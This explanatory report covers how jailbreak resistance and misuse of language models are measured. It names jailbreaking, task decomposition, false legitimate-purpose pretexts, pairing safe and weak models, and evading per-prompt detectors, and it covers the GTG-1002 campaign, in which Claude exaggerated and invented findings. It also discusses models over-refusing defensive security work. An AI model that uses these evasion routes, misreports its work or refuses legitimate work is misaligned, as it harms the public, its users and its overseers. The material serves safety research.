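*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used graders on answers that people had already labelled. One is a classifier trained for the job. The other five rely on a general language model, and Mu gave them all the same one so that only their methods would differ. On 400 answers from four older models, including GPT-4, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes. JADES splits each harmful request into smaller questions and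 scores the answer on each. Graders that ask for one overall verdict did worse.

A second set of 330 answers left out open refusals, which made it harder to grade. Human labellers judged 73 of the answers to be real successes. JailbreakBench, one of the single-verdict graders, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it called successes really were. Those figures imply that it counted 85 successes, of which 30 were failures, and missed 18 real ones. These errors partly cancelled, so the measured success rate was about 26%, close to the true rate of 22%.

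The grader's errors no longer cancel out when real successes are rare, as successes should be against a well-defended model. Suppose an attack truly works on 1% of requests, and the grader recognises every success but also counts 5.8% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate will be 6.7%, and most of that will be false positives. In practice the error should be smaller for a model that refuses flatly, because graders easily recognise a flat refusal, but safe completions are harder to classify.

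Mu's ranking of the graders is less certain than the general point. Each set of answers came from a team that had also built one of the graders, and both sets are only in English. However, JADES came first on both, including the one its developers had not made.

### Answers that comply without helping

An answer can comply with a harmful request and still be useless because it is vague, invented or wrong. StrongREJECT, another grader in Mu's comparison, accounts for this by scoring refusals zero and rating all other answers on how convincing and specific they are. A false recipe can be both, though, and a grader without expert knowledge may miss the error.

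A jailbreak can also make the model's answer worse, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. A model that has to write in a cipher or stay in character may do the underlying task less well. The tax can be measured by comparing the model's scores with and without the jailbreak, which is easiest on tasks where a program can check the answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this comparison for the best universal jailbreak that the company's automated search had found, using runs of hundreds of steps on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking system switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the tax was 0.6 points. The search took more than 700,000 GPU-hours, and an ordinary jailbreak may well reduce performance more. But a developer can't assume that a strong jailbreak will degrade the model's answers enough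 to protect the public.

### Hours of expert work

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, attack the safeguards of leading models, often in partnership with the companies that make them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The time it took to develop them varied enormously. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about this work by a member of the AISI team, gives approximate figures for two of the comparisons below.

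| Comparison | Better defended | Less well defended |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| One model, biological misuse against other kinds of harm | About 5 hours | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different companies | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

The top row compares two different kinds of work. For the earlier system, the expert found a publicly known attack and applied it. For the later one, the team had to invent a new attack. A company can produce such a difference by fixing every publicly known attack, which protects it against people who only copy. That protection lasts until someone publishes a new jailbreak. The seven-hour figure applies to the person who develops the attack, and others might need only minutes to reuse it until the company fixes it.

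Companies also choose which subjects to focus on. They have built classifiers aimed at biological weapons in particular, and a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block. AISI found that even within a protected category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models took about as little time to jailbreak as the least protected closed ones.

Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". The measurements come from one team, which may be lucky on one model and unlucky on the next. The team also keeps its tools and experience from earlier attacks, so the time could stay the same even if the safeguards improved. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but has not quantified the difference.

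AISI's experts succeeded again in 2026, when they developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's news report from that spring, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

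AISI and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds before its release in July, and OpenAI strengthened the system after each round. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive hacking. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks it knew of, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

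The seven-hour result was for biology, while the 2026 results were for cybersecurity, where companies have to let through much more legitimate work. The similar times of six or seven hours therefore don't show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

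### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, the research group behind the safety-gap study, has tried to measure effort in a way that doesn't depend on who is attacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into components and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They sent the models several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Each model's score is the estimated cost of finding such an attack with the toolkit.

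Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak. An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way.

A search that finds no working jailbreak gives only a lower bound on the cost of finding one. A standard estimate assumes that a share $p$ of all possible attacks would work and that the tester tries $n$ of them at random. The chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. So if 3,000 random attacks all fail, the share that works is probably below 1 in 1,000, and an attacker should expect to need at least 1,000 attempts. At a hypothetical price of $10 per attempt,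 that comes to at least $10,000. The bound rises as the tester spends more without finding a jailbreak, but it covers only attacks that the tester's toolkit can build, not new kinds of attack.

The threshold of three quarters also affects the results. An attack that works on 70% of requests doesn't count, although it would be very useful to someone with a single request in mind. Someone planning a long project needs many answers, so a reusable attack matters more to them than one that happens to work once. OpenAI uses the same reasoning in its planning. It expects serious cyberattacks to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a separate jailbreak for each exchange would add to the attacker's work.

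FAR.AI also acknowledges that it held some attacks back from the tests and that its headline prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, adding real jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The prices measure how hard it is to find an attack with this toolkit, not what anyone would pay for one.

The low figures are more reliable than the high ones, because the researchers actually found those attacks. Some of the components came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Models that are easy to jailbreak also limit what strong safeguards on other models can achieve. Someone refused by Claude can try Grok, and will be stopped only if Grok is less capable at the task. AISI therefore describes strong safeguards on the most capable models as a way to give society time to prepare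 before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found them repeatedly, often within hours. The results are compatible because the attackers differed in almost every respect.

FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known techniques, which a company is most likely to have defended against already. AISI used specialists who develop new attacks and adapt them. They also had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, which let them read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the exact wording of the policy, and see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An attacker with that information learns something from every failure, while an ordinary user learns only that the system blocked an answer and may lose their account by trying too often.

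AISI and FAR.AI probably also tested different versions of the system. AISI reported jailbreaks from the rounds before launch, when OpenAI was blocking them as they came in. FAR.AI published its results almost three weeks after launch, by which time the system should have had those fixes.

Breaking GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore cost less than $14,000. Even at a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000. That sum excludes the expert's years of training and the grey-box access, which is not for sale. For an attacker with neither, the leaderboard is probably the better guide to the effort required. For a well-funded group with its own specialists, AISI's results are a better guide, though such a group would lack grey-box access and need longer, and neither test measured how much longer.

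### Whether more capable models resist better

AISI sees little sign that models become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks submitted to a public competition. The $R^2$ was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies noted that more capable models did tend to resist slightly better, but the effect was tiny compared with the 40-fold difference between the two systems released six months apart. He attributes the large gains to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training.

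Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion for defenders in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They had language models attack other language models in over 600 pairings, with 29 targets. The attacking model wrote a prompt, received the target's answer and feedback on it, and tried again, up to 25 times for each harmful request. The researchers first removed the attackers' refusals, because a safety-trained model usually declines to take part. For each pairing, they took the best result from four attack methods.

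They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and converted each score $p$ with the function $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The capability gap between an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$ is then

$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)$$

The attack success rate (ASR) followed an S-shaped curve:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR})=k\,\delta+b$$

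The typical values across targets were $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. For their forecast, the researchers treated a human attacker as equivalent to a model scoring 89.8%. By their formula, this attacker would succeed on 64% of requests against a target scoring 80%, 31% against a target with the same score as the attacker, and 11% against a target scoring 95%. If the trend holds, people will gradually become unable to jailbreak models by hand.

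Among the target models, the fit between capability and resistance had an $R^2$ of 0.83, far above AISI's figure. But Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models, which resisted attacks much better than their capability predicted. The researchers suspect that Meta's particular safety training explains this. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, and an early Llama 3 model had apparently been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models returned to the trend. The four exceptions would be expected if investment in safety matters more than capability, so excluding them removes some of the best evidence for AISI's view.

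The range of models also matters. Panfilov's targets ran from a model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and a correlation is easier to see across a wide range. AISI concentrates on leading systems, which are closer in ability, so a trend that is strong over the whole range could be almost invisible among them.

Neither study separates the effect of capability from that of safety training. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, and companies rarely disclose how much. Some of the apparent effect of capability in Panfilov's results may therefore come from that training. Every leading closed model in the study also scored higher than every attacker. The low success rates against these models show that weaker language models make poor attackers, but don't establish that the targets are secure.

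The forecast for human attackers is the weakest part of the argument. An exam score is a poor measure of what an experienced jailbreaker knows, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people reuse tricks from one request to the next, which their automated attacks don't do. AISI's experts were still jailbreaking OpenAI's newest models in 2026, but they had inside knowledge of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this wasn't a fair test of the forecast.

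Greater model capability can also make defense harder. AISI, like Wei, is concerned about models that can decode text their classifiers can't. And since Panfilov's curve depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, a strong new open-weight model makes every existing product easier to attack. A model's score in subjects such as psychology was the best predictor of its success as an attacker, better than its score in the natural sciences, which would make sense if jailbreaking is partly persuasion.

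On present evidence, greater capability probably helps a model resist simple and automated attacks, but it has not yet protected any model from a skilled team of attackers. The largest documented gains in resistance came when companies set out to prevent jailbreaks on a particular subject.

### What the figures show about training alone

AISI's figures in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars both measure the effort needed to jailbreak a complete system. A tester has to get past the harmlessness training, the classifiers and any other monitoring to succeed, so any one of these may have been the obstacle when a tester fails.

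Davies's comparison within a single model comes closest to separating the effect of training from that of the additional classifiers. The model has the same parameters whether someone asks about a pathogen or another kind of harm, but the additional classifiers mostly cover biology. The 10 minutes are a reasonable rough guide to how long ordinary training holds up against an expert when there are few other safeguards. The rest of the five hours reflects the combined effect of the classifiers and any extra training on biology, since companies can train a model harder on that subject than on others, and Davies lists extra training among their investments.

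OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that a good part of such differences comes from outside the training. On deliberately difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous material in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The share it missed was almost four times as large in cybersecurity, the field in which AISI reported its jailbreaks.

Harmlessness training can add substantial protection to a system even if an expert can beat the training alone in minutes. In a hypothetical system, one attempt in 10 gets past the training, one in 30 gets past the classifier, and the two fail independently. An attacker would need about 10 attempts on average against the training alone, 30 against the classifier alone and 300 against both, so adding training to the classifier multiplies the attempts needed by ten. The benefit is smaller if the same trick tends to defeat both layers.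 OpenAI says it trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make that less likely.

Tests of the model without its surrounding safeguards give more direct evidence. OpenAI ran difficult multi-turn jailbreaks against GPT-5.6 Sol alone and found it about as resistant as GPT-5.5. On the most severe biology prompts, 94.3% of its responses were safe, slightly down from 95.8%, while it became much better at answering harmless biology questions. OpenAI also reports that the new model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. That figure doesn't measure how hard the safeguards are to fool, and OpenAI treats its jailbreak scores as directional only. Still, the company tightened the safeguards considerably between these two models, while the trained model's own resistance hardly changed.

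In the CyberGym test, too, the safeguards did more than training to block the tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of them without any jailbreak, so its training can have done little to stop it. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the best automated jailbreak, and none after OpenAI added further protections against that jailbreak. Training prevented so little partly because OpenAI wants the model to help people find flaws in their own software, and so doesn't train it to refuse all such work. The company relies on the surrounding safeguards to distinguish defenders from intruders.

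## Misuse through requests that look harmless

People look for software flaws either to fix them or to exploit them, and both groups may ask a language model for the same help. A model that helps both is behaving as its developer trained it to, and neither group needs a jailbreak. Someone can also get help with a harmful project by splitting it into ordinary-looking questions. Harmlessness training does little to prevent either kind of misuse because it teaches a model to judge single answers, while the harm lies in the user's purpose or in the combination of many answers.

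### Good answers that add up to harm

In preference training, a rater compares two answers within one conversation, so the reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on that conversation and the answer. Suppose a user asks $n$ questions in separate conversations and uses the answers for some purpose $z$. The model earns a total reward of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i,y_i)$$

while the harm is a function $H(y_1,\dots,y_n,z)$ of all the answers and the purpose. If students and engineers ask similar questions every day, each helpful answer earns a high reward, and the user ends up with everything the project needs. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because a perfect judge who saw only one conversation at a time would approve of each answer too.

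*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of a man who detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. A search engine could probably have answered most of these questions, so the case is weak evidence that the chatbot made much difference. But a safety test made up of requests for bomb-making instructions would not have covered his questions.

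Researchers use the term decomposition for deliberately splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Unlike a jailbreak, which gets the model to answer a request it should have refused, a good decomposition may not include any request that the model should refuse.

### Combining a safe model with a weak one

Safety tests usually check whether a model can accomplish a malicious task by itself. A leading model may pass because it refuses, and a small open-weight model may pass because it isn't capable enough. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) describes how an attacker can use the two together. Many malicious tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy but malicious one, so the attacker can give the difficult part to the leading model and the easy part to the weak model. The leading model never produces anything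 malicious, so even refusing every malicious request would not prevent this misuse.

When nobody can see how to divide a malicious task, the weak model can suggest harmless tasks related to it. The leading model solves those, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples.

One experiment measured how often models could write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. It used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the leading models tested, scored zero alone because it nearly always refused. The table shows the weak models' success rates alone and when editing a secure program that Opus had written.

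| Weak model | By itself | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Splitting the task was not enough without the second model. When Jones and colleagues gave both parts to the same weak model, Llama 2 70B succeeded only 3.3% of the time, and Mistral did worse than when they asked it for the flawed program outright.

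The automated method roughly doubled Mixtral's success rate on 130 hacking tasks, from 10.8% by itself to 21.5% with help from Opus, which succeeded on 1.5% by itself. In a test with image generators, the combination produced the forbidden explicit images in 14% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of scene, while neither model exceeded 12% by itself. The combination also did better in a fourth experiment, on manipulative tweets, but this is the weakest evidence of the four because GPT-4 played the people the tweets were meant to manipulate.

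One language model wrote the coding tasks and another graded the resulting programs, which some of the researchers struggled to judge without such help. Grading errors could easily explain Mixtral's six-point gain in the first experiment, but are unlikely to explain Llama's 40-point gain. Jones and colleagues also did not try exhaustively to jailbreak the leading models, and they accept that a good jailbreak might have outperformed the combination of models on some tasks. They argue that decomposition would still work if jailbreaks became impossible.

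They expect the danger to grow as both kinds of model improve. That seems right until the weak model can do the whole task alone, when there is no longer a need to combine the two. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) claims that open models, especially in groups, have already reached that point and are as good as the leading companies' models, and that guardrails on those companies' models will fail in the long term. The essay doesn't test whether the models are equally good, and the results with Opus came from a time when combining models was worthwhile because of the gap between them.

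### A benchmark for covert misuse

Brown and colleagues found that existing tests could not measure how much a well-defended model helps someone who uses decomposition. The requests in standard jailbreak benchmarks are openly harmful but often easy, and an attacker who can already do a task with a weak model gains nothing from a strong one. With a simple jailbreak, most of the weak open models the researchers tried scored above 80% on one such benchmark's chemical, biological and cybercrime requests.

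Tests of dangerous knowledge are harder, but models rarely refuse them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which the safety-gap study used. The questions are harmless in themselves, so answering them broke no rule, and the test can't be used to measure whether an attack gets past refusals.

The new benchmark, *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD), therefore needed questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and strong models without refusals can answer. The researchers had a language model rewrite Proxy questions into 4,800 more dangerous candidates. Several strong models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of these, and Claude refused 1,227 of those. Of the refused questions, the weak models got only 50 biology questions wrong. The researchers made a set of cybersecurity questions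 in the same way.

They define misuse uplift on a set of tasks $T$ as

$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. The next table gives the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly. For each model, it shows the best of four jailbreak methods and the researchers' improved version of decomposition. Every attack could call the strong model 12 times per question.

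| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its clearest advantage against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. A jailbreak worked better than decomposition against Gemini, which answered most questions anyway. A developer that focuses only on stopping jailbreaks may therefore leave decomposition as the easier route.

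The scoring exaggerates the gap for GPT-5. In the decomposition attack, the weak model always picks a final answer and may be right by luck, whereas a jailbreak that ends in a refusal scores zero. If the attacker guessed among the four options after every failed jailbreak, the 18.7% would rise to as much as 39%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the uplift from GPT-5 is nearer 26 points than 50. With only 50 questions, the standard error is about 7 points when generalising to other questions of this kind.

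Under the original form of the attack, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. Their safeguards must therefore have flagged many of these questions as suspicious, but the weak model could often do without the missing answers. Splitting lowered the score on Proxy questions, which the strong model would answer directly. So splitting does not make a model more capable, and the gain on the refused questions came from knowledge that the strong model would otherwise have withheld.

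### Tracking a user across conversations

If the harm is spread over many queries, the obvious defence is to look at the queries together. Brown and colleagues compared detectors by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Checking prompts one at a time worked poorly. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.71 for jailbreak prompts and 0.60 for fragments of decomposed questions. After further training on examples of these attacks, it reached 0.89 for jailbreaks but only 0.76 for fragments.

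The researchers then tried to detect harmful users instead of harmful prompts. A detector that checks a user's most recent queries works well if half of them are harmful, but an attacker can hide the harmful ones by sending enough innocent queries after them. The researchers instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general model. Diluting the harmful queries still increased false alarms considerably.

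A detector with an AUC of 0.86 can still flag many innocent customers. If the scores of attackers and innocent users follow normal distributions with the same spread, it can catch about 75% of attackers while flagging 20% of innocent users. Among 100,000 users with ten attackers, it would flag seven or eight attackers and about 20,000 innocent users. A developer could flag far fewer people, but would then miss most attackers.

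The real figures for the general public should be better than that, because the innocent users in this test were also asking fragments of questions about biological or cyber threats, which are much harder to tell from an attacker's questions than requests for recipes or travel advice. But these test users do resemble biologists and security staff, who would suffer most from false alarms. The method also requires a provider that can link all of a person's queries. An attacker who used several accounts or several companies would leave each detector with only part of the evidence.

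### Cyber tasks in small steps

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied decomposition as a method for script kiddies, attackers who depend on other people's tools. They chose eight offensive tasks that such an attacker might realistically attempt with few resources, covering five of the categories security professionals use to classify attackers' tactics. They divided each task into steps, had experts check that the steps were feasible, and then gave the steps to ten models from four families, all from about mid-2025.

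The models rarely refused tasks given step by step, and most produced functionally complete code. The code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was the closest to ready for use. The same models recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation, so a failure to understand the danger doesn't fully explain why they helped. But not every answer may be a failure, because many of these steps have ordinary uses, and a model that refused them all would fail to help many programmers.

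To test whether the code made a practical difference, Che and colleagues recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with model-written code got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A task-by-task analysis was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform one without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% includes an even chance.

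These results probably understate what a novice can do now, because the participants worked with code from older models, and today's coding agents also run the code they write. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without cyber expertise can now solve some hacking challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. Novices with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025 had found the same challenges hard.

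*Helpful to a Fault* points out that most misuse benchmarks for agents give the model only one instruction. A low misuse score on such a benchmark is poor evidence of how the model will respond to someone who asks for one piece of a harmful task at a time. The paper proposes an automated tester that follows an illicit plan over many turns while posing as an innocent user.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, a March 2026 study of cybercrime forums, found users getting help from language models with fairly generic programming jobs, which they broke into generic steps much as any programmer would. It also found no serious malware for sale that incorporated language models. Much of the discussion was about business models rather than technique. Forums give only a partial view of crime, since capable groups have little reason to discuss their methods there, but the study is a useful check on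 laboratory results.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known real attack using divided tasks was the work of a much more capable group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

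Claude's training should have made it refuse, but Anthropic reports that the attackers avoided this in two ways. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude it was helping to test defences. Their software also divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude that did not see the wider plan. Most of the work used standard open-source tools that honest security testers also use.

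A classic jailbreak asks a model to play a character without rules. Here, Claude could believe the false story and still follow its ordinary rules, which allow it to help an authorised tester. It wrongly believed the user was one and had no way to check. The attackers were eventually caught through a pattern of sustained activity across many requests, not through a refusal of any single one.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at several operations per second. People still chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for only two to ten minutes, but the attack would have stopped without the decisions the operator made in that time. Operators also had to check Claude's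 results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have credentials that did not work.

Security specialists criticised the report heavily. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that it lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. He also pointed to the low success rate. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer. It also quoted the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff".

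Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that attackers could get models to cooperate when other people can't. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asks why models give these attackers what they want 90% of the time. But Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of requests it accepted. The attackers may have met many refusals and rephrased their requests.

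The critics are right that outsiders can't verify how autonomous the operation was. Anthropic is the only source for the 80% to 90% figure, it sees only what happens on its own systems, and it profits from a reputation for powerful models. The most important claim here is the more modest one that attackers can get a safety-trained model to take part in an attack by lying about their purpose and dividing up the tasks. Anthropic had less reason to invent that, since it meant admitting that its safeguards failed for a while. Controlled tests also support the claim.

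### The same request from a defender and an attacker

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe a test they ran at Irregular, an AI security company. They wrote two requests to collect credentials from a company's cloud storage and delete the logs. The requested actions were identical, and only the opening words about the purpose differed. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other.

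It makes sense to refuse someone who admits to bad intentions, because few people would claim them falsely. A claim of good intentions deserves much less trust, since attackers have every reason to make it. Linder and colleagues therefore propose that developers decide by the technical content of a request and ignore the stated purpose. Their framework rates each request on five properties:

- *Offensive action contribution* is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
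- *Offensive risk* is the harm that could follow if the user had bad intentions.
- *Technical complexity* is the level of expertise in the answer.
- *Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- *Expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often honest people would make such a request.

The ratings can distinguish between requests that older schemes group together. For example, making a program start automatically is routine on a Windows computer but unusual on a certain type of network device. Three standard classifications of attacks put requests to do this on either device in the same category, but Irregular's experts rated the network device request as riskier, more complex and less common among honest users.

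The framework leaves developers to decide which requests to allow. Its strictest example policy allows a request only if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that such a policy would probably block many useful defensive requests.

No amount of training can remove this conflict when two people send the same text. The model has one distribution of answers, $\pi(y\mid x)$, and both people get an answer drawn from it. Let $m$ be the share of people sending $x$ who are malicious, $H$ the harm that an answer adds in their hands, and $B$ its benefit to anyone else. On average, refusing is better when

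$$mH>(1-m)B,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm is 500 times the benefit, the threshold is one malicious sender in 501, or about 0.2%. If one sender in 200 is malicious, the model should refuse, even though it will turn away 199 legitimate users for each attacker. If only one in 2,000 is, the model should answer and will occasionally help an attacker. Better training can help a model estimate $m$, $H$ and $B$, which corrects refusals based on a misunderstanding. For any given text, though, a stricter rule reduces help to attackers only by refusing more legitimate users.

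Attackers can exploit the same threshold through decomposition, which splits a harmful task into smaller requests. Each fragment contributes less to an attack than the whole task does, which lowers $H$, and more people have innocent reasons to ask for it, which lowers $m$. An attacker who divides the task finely enough can bring every fragment below the threshold, even if the whole task was far above it. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has this weakness because it rates one prompt at a time. Lowering the threshold to catch the fragments would mean refusing ordinary requests that resemble them.

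Refusals already hinder some defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues used 2,390 real examples from a national cyber defence competition for students and found that safety-trained models tend to refuse authorised defensive work when its wording resembles that of an attack. The published over-refusal rates can miss this if they come from milder requests. A refusal may also harm the defender more than the attacker, because an attacker can usually take the time to reword the request or try another model, while a defender dealing with a live intrusion needs an answer at once.

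## Why novices and experts may respond differently

Two people who send a model the same harmful request may differ in what they could do with the answer and in what they do after a refusal. The first difference depends on domain skill, which is knowledge relevant to the harmful task, such as virology or network intrusion. The second depends on jailbreak skill, which is knowledge of how to get past a model's safeguards. The labels "novice" and "expert" tend to merge these skills, but a person may have only one of them, like a microbiology professor who has never tried to get around a refusal or a teenager who jailbreaks chatbots for fun but knows no microbiology.

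### Two skills and four kinds of user

| User | Domain skill | Jailbreak skill | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Low | Low | Gives up or looks elsewhere |
| Hobby jailbreaker | Low | High | Gets an answer but can't tell whether it is right |
| Specialist | High | Low | Loses some help, but may recover much of it through ordinary technical questions |
| Skilled team | High | High | Loses time |

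Harmlessness training protects best against novices. Its effect on experts is harder to predict, because domain skill can partly replace jailbreak skill. Someone who understands a project well knows how to divide it into innocent-looking questions, and the model may not refuse any of them.

Jailbreak skill is also easier to borrow than domain skill. An amateur can copy a published jailbreak in minutes, but laboratory skill takes years of practice. Groups can combine the two. When Anthropic tested one of its models for dangerous biology capabilities, each team had a biologist, an operational expert and a person skilled at using language models.

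The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives some idea of how much skill helps in jailbreaking a model. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks (63) and 77% of the expert-guided ones (385) were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert-guided attacks were also much more likely to work in three or more fields of risk.

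Neither kind of attack produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so expertise made no difference on these well-defended models, at least with techniques that were already public. It made a large difference on the weakly defended models, although a patient amateur could have run more random attacks instead.

Persistence also matters. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. An amateur who stops after one refusal does not apply that pressure.

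### Scoring the two skills separately

Developers have begun to rate jailbreaks by what they give an attacker and how much skill they take to use. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes to get a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

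The draft separates domain skill from jailbreak skill. Capability gain, the axis for domain skill, depends on whether a jailbreak's output would speed up experienced attackers or help only novices. Jailbreak skill falls under ease of weaponization, which depends on how good someone must be with language models to turn a known technique into a working attack. The other two axes are the range of tasks the technique works on and how easily an attacker could find it.

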